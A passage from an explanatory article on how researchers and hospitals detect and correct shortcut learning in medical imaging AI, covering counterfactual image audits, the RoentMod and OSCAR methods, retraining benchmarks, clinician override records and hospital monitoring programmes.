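DeGrave and colleagues tested this directly by shifting the colours of all 20,260 dermatoscope images in their collection. Making the images pinker moved one academic system's outputs towards benign and one app's towards malignant, as expected from the generated pairs. The largest average change was 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1, enough to reverse some borderline results.

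In ordinary photographs, darker surrounding skin was the second most common difference, and it made the systems more likely to predict melanoma. The effect was most prominent in the competition system, whose training images showed only light skin. Skin tone and lighting could not be separated in the generated images, so they do not prove that the systems responded to skin tone. Either explanation would matter for patients with dark skin, since cameras often capture it less accurately.

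The audit's evidence on colour is convincing because the researchers changed colour alone and measured the result. The evidence for hair and skin texture is weaker because the generator could change several things at once. A difference that appeared often did not necessarily affect a system strongly. The team included only photographs for which all five systems' pairs passed its quality checks, so the audit may have missed cues in images that were harder to redraw.

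### Why the dermatologists could see the cues

At the bedside, a doctor sees one image and has to guess which of its many features influenced the AI's answer. The dermatologists saw two versions of the same lesion that had produced opposite answers, so they only had to describe the differences, which is much easier than inferring a cause from a heatmap.

They also had hundreds of pairs and no patient waiting. A brown spot in one malignant version could be an accident, but it is a pattern if it keeps appearing across pairs. The dermatologists each needed about 30 minutes for 20 pairs, or about 24 hours for all 960, not counting the quality checks.

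The method depends on what people can see and name, so it would probably not have revealed the signal that lets networks recognise race in heavily filtered X-rays. Deciding whether a named cue is spurious also takes medical judgment. For example, brown spots on the surrounding skin are not in melanoma guidelines, but they can reflect sun exposure, which is a real risk factor.

### Newer ways to expose a shortcut

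*RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes a free tool that adds a chosen disease to a real chest X-ray in under two seconds on a consumer graphics card. The researchers added one finding at a time to normal X-rays and ran four existing models on the results. In every model, adding one finding changed the predictions for the others. In the model with the smallest effects, adding a lung mass raised every other prediction by 20 to 58 percentiles.

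Some of those changes may have been correct. Two radiologists reviewed 800 edited images. When the tool had added a finding other than an enlarged heart, they also saw an enlarged heart in 35% to 50% of images for most findings, and in 92% for fluid in the lungs. A model that reports an enlarged heart in those cases is correct. It is harder to explain why fluid in the lungs should raise the predicted probability of a hernia.

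Cooke and colleagues then trained a network on real and edited images together. It relied less on unrelated findings, and its AUC improved for five of six conditions on outside data. But it also learned a weaker shortcut in the opposite direction. It tended to underestimate one disease when another was present, probably because each edited image had only one added finding.

Edited images are especially useful when the test data contain the same bias as the training data, because ordinary accuracy figures hide the shortcut. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) tested a network that had learned to link fluid around the lungs with the view from which staff took the X-ray. Under the strongest bias, changing the view changed the prediction at a rate of 0.593. The rate fell to 0.115 after the researchers added edited images to the training data.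 The researchers acknowledge that such edits rest on strong assumptions that real data probably violate.

*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) avoids training a separate image generator by building the altered image from the classifier's own explanation. The paper's rationale is that realism matters less to an auditor than having an image close to the original that changes the classifier's answer. However, a doctor may find an unrealistic image harder to interpret.

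*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) describes OSCAR, a method for finding shortcuts that people may not be able to see. To test whether a model relies on a patient's sex, the auditor trains two more models. One, the balanced model, learns to detect the disease from data in which sex and disease are unrelated. The other learns to predict sex. Software divides the images into regions, ranks the regions by their importance in each model's heatmaps, and takes each region's median rank across all images. It then calculates how closely the tested model's ranking matches the sex model's, after accounting for the balanced model's ranking.

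The researchers tried this on chest X-ray models trained on 10,000 images, in which all but 50 followed a planted link between sex and fluid around the lungs. The correlation was 0.76 to 0.92, where 0 means no match and 1 a perfect one, and it fell towards zero as they added more exceptions to the link. A simpler test, which checks whether the patient's sex can be recognised from the model's internal representation, did not distinguish biased models from balanced ones well. For one type of network, the AUC for recognising sex was 0.92 in the biased model and 0.91 in the balanced one.

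OSCAR makes better use of heatmaps than a doctor can with one patient, because features that heatmaps mark in every model should largely cancel out. But it still depends on the quality of the heatmaps and needs roughly aligned images and a record of each patient's sex. Finding the suspect regions also did little to fix the problem in X-rays. When Achara and colleagues reduced the influence of those regions, accuracy for the worst-served group rose from 21% to 75% in one model of faces, but in the two chest X-ray models it went from 26% to 30% and from 35% to 33%.

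### Retraining the model

Developers have more effective options because they can retrain the model. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* compares several of these options on a similar problem, in which sex and fluid around the lungs were linked in 95% of the training images. It tests the networks on images with the link reversed.

| Training method | AUC, chest X-rays | AUC, retinal scans |
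|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Rebalancing | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Rebalancing and disentanglement | 0.85 | 0.98 |

Rebalancing shows the network the rare combinations more often. Disentanglement splits the network's internal representation into one part for the disease and another for the cue, then penalises any statistical dependence between them. The table shows the version of disentanglement that performed most consistently. On the retinal scans, where the cue was an artificial image filter, it clearly added to the benefit of rebalancing. On X-rays, nearly all of the improvement came from rebalancing.

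The X-ray networks still differed internally. After rebalancing alone, a classifier could recover the patient's sex from the disease part with 67% accuracy. With disentanglement, this fell to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. It is unclear whether this difference would matter in a clinic, since the AUCs were almost equal. The benchmark covers one known cue at a time, and according to the benchmark paper, a model may switch to another shortcut after training removes the first. A developer therefore has to repeat the audit after each repair.

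### What override records can add

All these methods need somebody to suspect a problem or decide to look for one, and override records could provide leads. If several doctors write that the model missed a collapsed lung in a patient without a drain, the hospital knows to start by comparing the model's results in patients with and without drains.

Hospitals have already found faults in rule-based alerts by reading the reasons clinicians gave for overriding them. Healthcare IT News' *How 'cranky comments' can help spot CDS alert errors* reports that a student at Partners HealthCare in Boston noticed some of these faults by chance. In the study that followed, *Cranky comments*, override comments exposed malfunctions in 26% of the hospital system's active rules.

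*Real-Time User Feedback to Support Clinical Decision Support System Improvement* (Rubins, McCoy and colleagues, 2022) describes daily reviews of such comments at Mass General Brigham in Boston and Vanderbilt in Nashville. Together, the two organisations collected 623,270 comments. One alert warned that a heart surgery patient had not received a beta blocker, and a clinician commented that the patient had received one. The team found that its list of beta blockers omitted carvedilol, and the alert fired 97% less often after they corrected the list. The reviews did not cover predictive models, for which the hospitals had no equivalent way to collect feedback.

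A missing drug is easier to find than an AI's shortcut, because one comment can lead straight to the faulty rule, while finding a shortcut means looking for a pattern. Overrides are also a biased sample of the model's errors. Suppose a model is wrong for 20 of 100 patients over 80 and for 10 of 100 younger patients. Doctors catch only five of the errors in the older patients, because pneumonia seems plausible at that age, but eight of those in the younger patients. The override records would show more errors in the younger group, although the model is wrong twice as often for the older one.

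A disagreement also doesn't show who was right. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, a study from Singapore, the AI was right in about 55% of its disagreements with consultants and 67% of those with junior residents. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, which covered children with brittle bones, a majority of the radiologists disagreed with the AI 86 times and was right 76 times. A hospital that counted every override as an AI error would be wrong more than half the time in the first study and about 12% of the time in the second.

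Often nobody checks the disputed cases. *Prospective Diagnostic Accuracy and Technical Feasibility of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Rib Fracture Detection* notes that not every patient with a disputed rib fracture had a CT scan, and its authors reviewed only 11 disputed cases in detail. The reasons clinicians type when they override an alert may not help either. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, a study of two Saudi hospitals, found that 68% of 13,461 typed reasons were meaningless strings of letters.

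A hospital can correct for selective overriding by also checking a random sample of accepted recommendations. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, the clinician accepted 860 recommendations, 50 of them wrong. Checking a random 86 of the 860, or one in ten, would reveal about five errors, which suggests about 50 overall. This estimate would be imprecise, but reviewing only the overrides would miss all 50 errors.

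### What hospitals have found in their AI systems

The Mayo Clinic has one of the more developed monitoring programmes. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes 17 imaging algorithms that the clinic built in-house and runs more than 10,000 times a week. For four of them, radiologists mark each output as accepted, rejected or needing rework. Staff can also report errors, and software raises an alert when images arrive from a new scanner model.

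The monitoring showed that two algorithms had stopped receiving images, one because someone had renamed a type of scan. It also caught a new user who was recording decisions on the wrong algorithm's results. None of these problems was a shortcut. A count of weekly runs can show that a model has stopped working, but it can't show whether a working model relies on a shortcut.

A closer attempt to find patterns in errors is *Educational insights of artificial intelligence assisted chest radiograph interpretation*, in which an independent radiologist reviewed disagreements between AI and radiologists. Common causes of false alarms included shadows from nipples, shoulder blades and blood vessels seen end-on. These shadows can look like tumours, so the errors don't establish that the AI used a shortcut, but radiologists can check for such shadows before accepting an alarm.

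Most hospitals seem to do less. Chow, Lee and Wu (2025) interviewed 16 radiologists in Europe and the United States in 2024 for *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*. The most common method was to compare the AI's results with radiology reports by hand, and the main obstacles were a lack of resources and uncertainty about how to monitor so many different products. Some hospitals also had incomplete demographic data, which makes it hard to compare groups of patients.

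### Who should do which part

Clinicians are best placed to report what they saw in a particular patient, but they can't reasonably be expected to prove that the model uses a shortcut. The hospital holds the records, so it can collect these reports, confirm the diagnoses and compare error rates. The developer can run altered images through the model, retrain it and warn every other hospital that uses it. If a hospital finds that sensitivity is 25 percentage points lower in patients without a drain, it should tell its clinicians at once, without waiting for the developer to establish why.

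Many hospitals may be unable to do even their share of the work. Most couldn't run an audit like the one by DeGrave and colleagues, which required access to the models themselves and ten generators that each took between a week and a month to train on one graphics card. The simple comparison takes fewer resources but still needs enough patients. If 2% of X-rays show an untreated collapse, as in the earlier example, finding 100 cases means searching about 5,000 X-rays and having someone confirm the diagnoses.

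Small hospitals could pool their cases. Ten hospitals that each see ten such patients a year would have 100 cases after one year. They would need to compare patients with and without drains within each hospital, or a difference between hospitals could look like an effect of the drain. Chow and colleagues also recommend regional networks to support small hospitals. For rule-based alerts, *Cranky comments* suggests searching override comments for a list of irritated words, which even a hospital with few resources could do.

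Cost is therefore a good reason for a hospital to leave the technical audit to developers, but a weaker reason to do no checking at all. Before buying a system, the hospital can at least ask for its sensitivity with and without the obvious cues, and for the number of patients behind each figure. Radiologists told Chow and colleagues that slow approval for data sharing limits vendors' ability to monitor their products, so a hospital that expects a developer to find shortcuts also has to let the developer see where the model failed.
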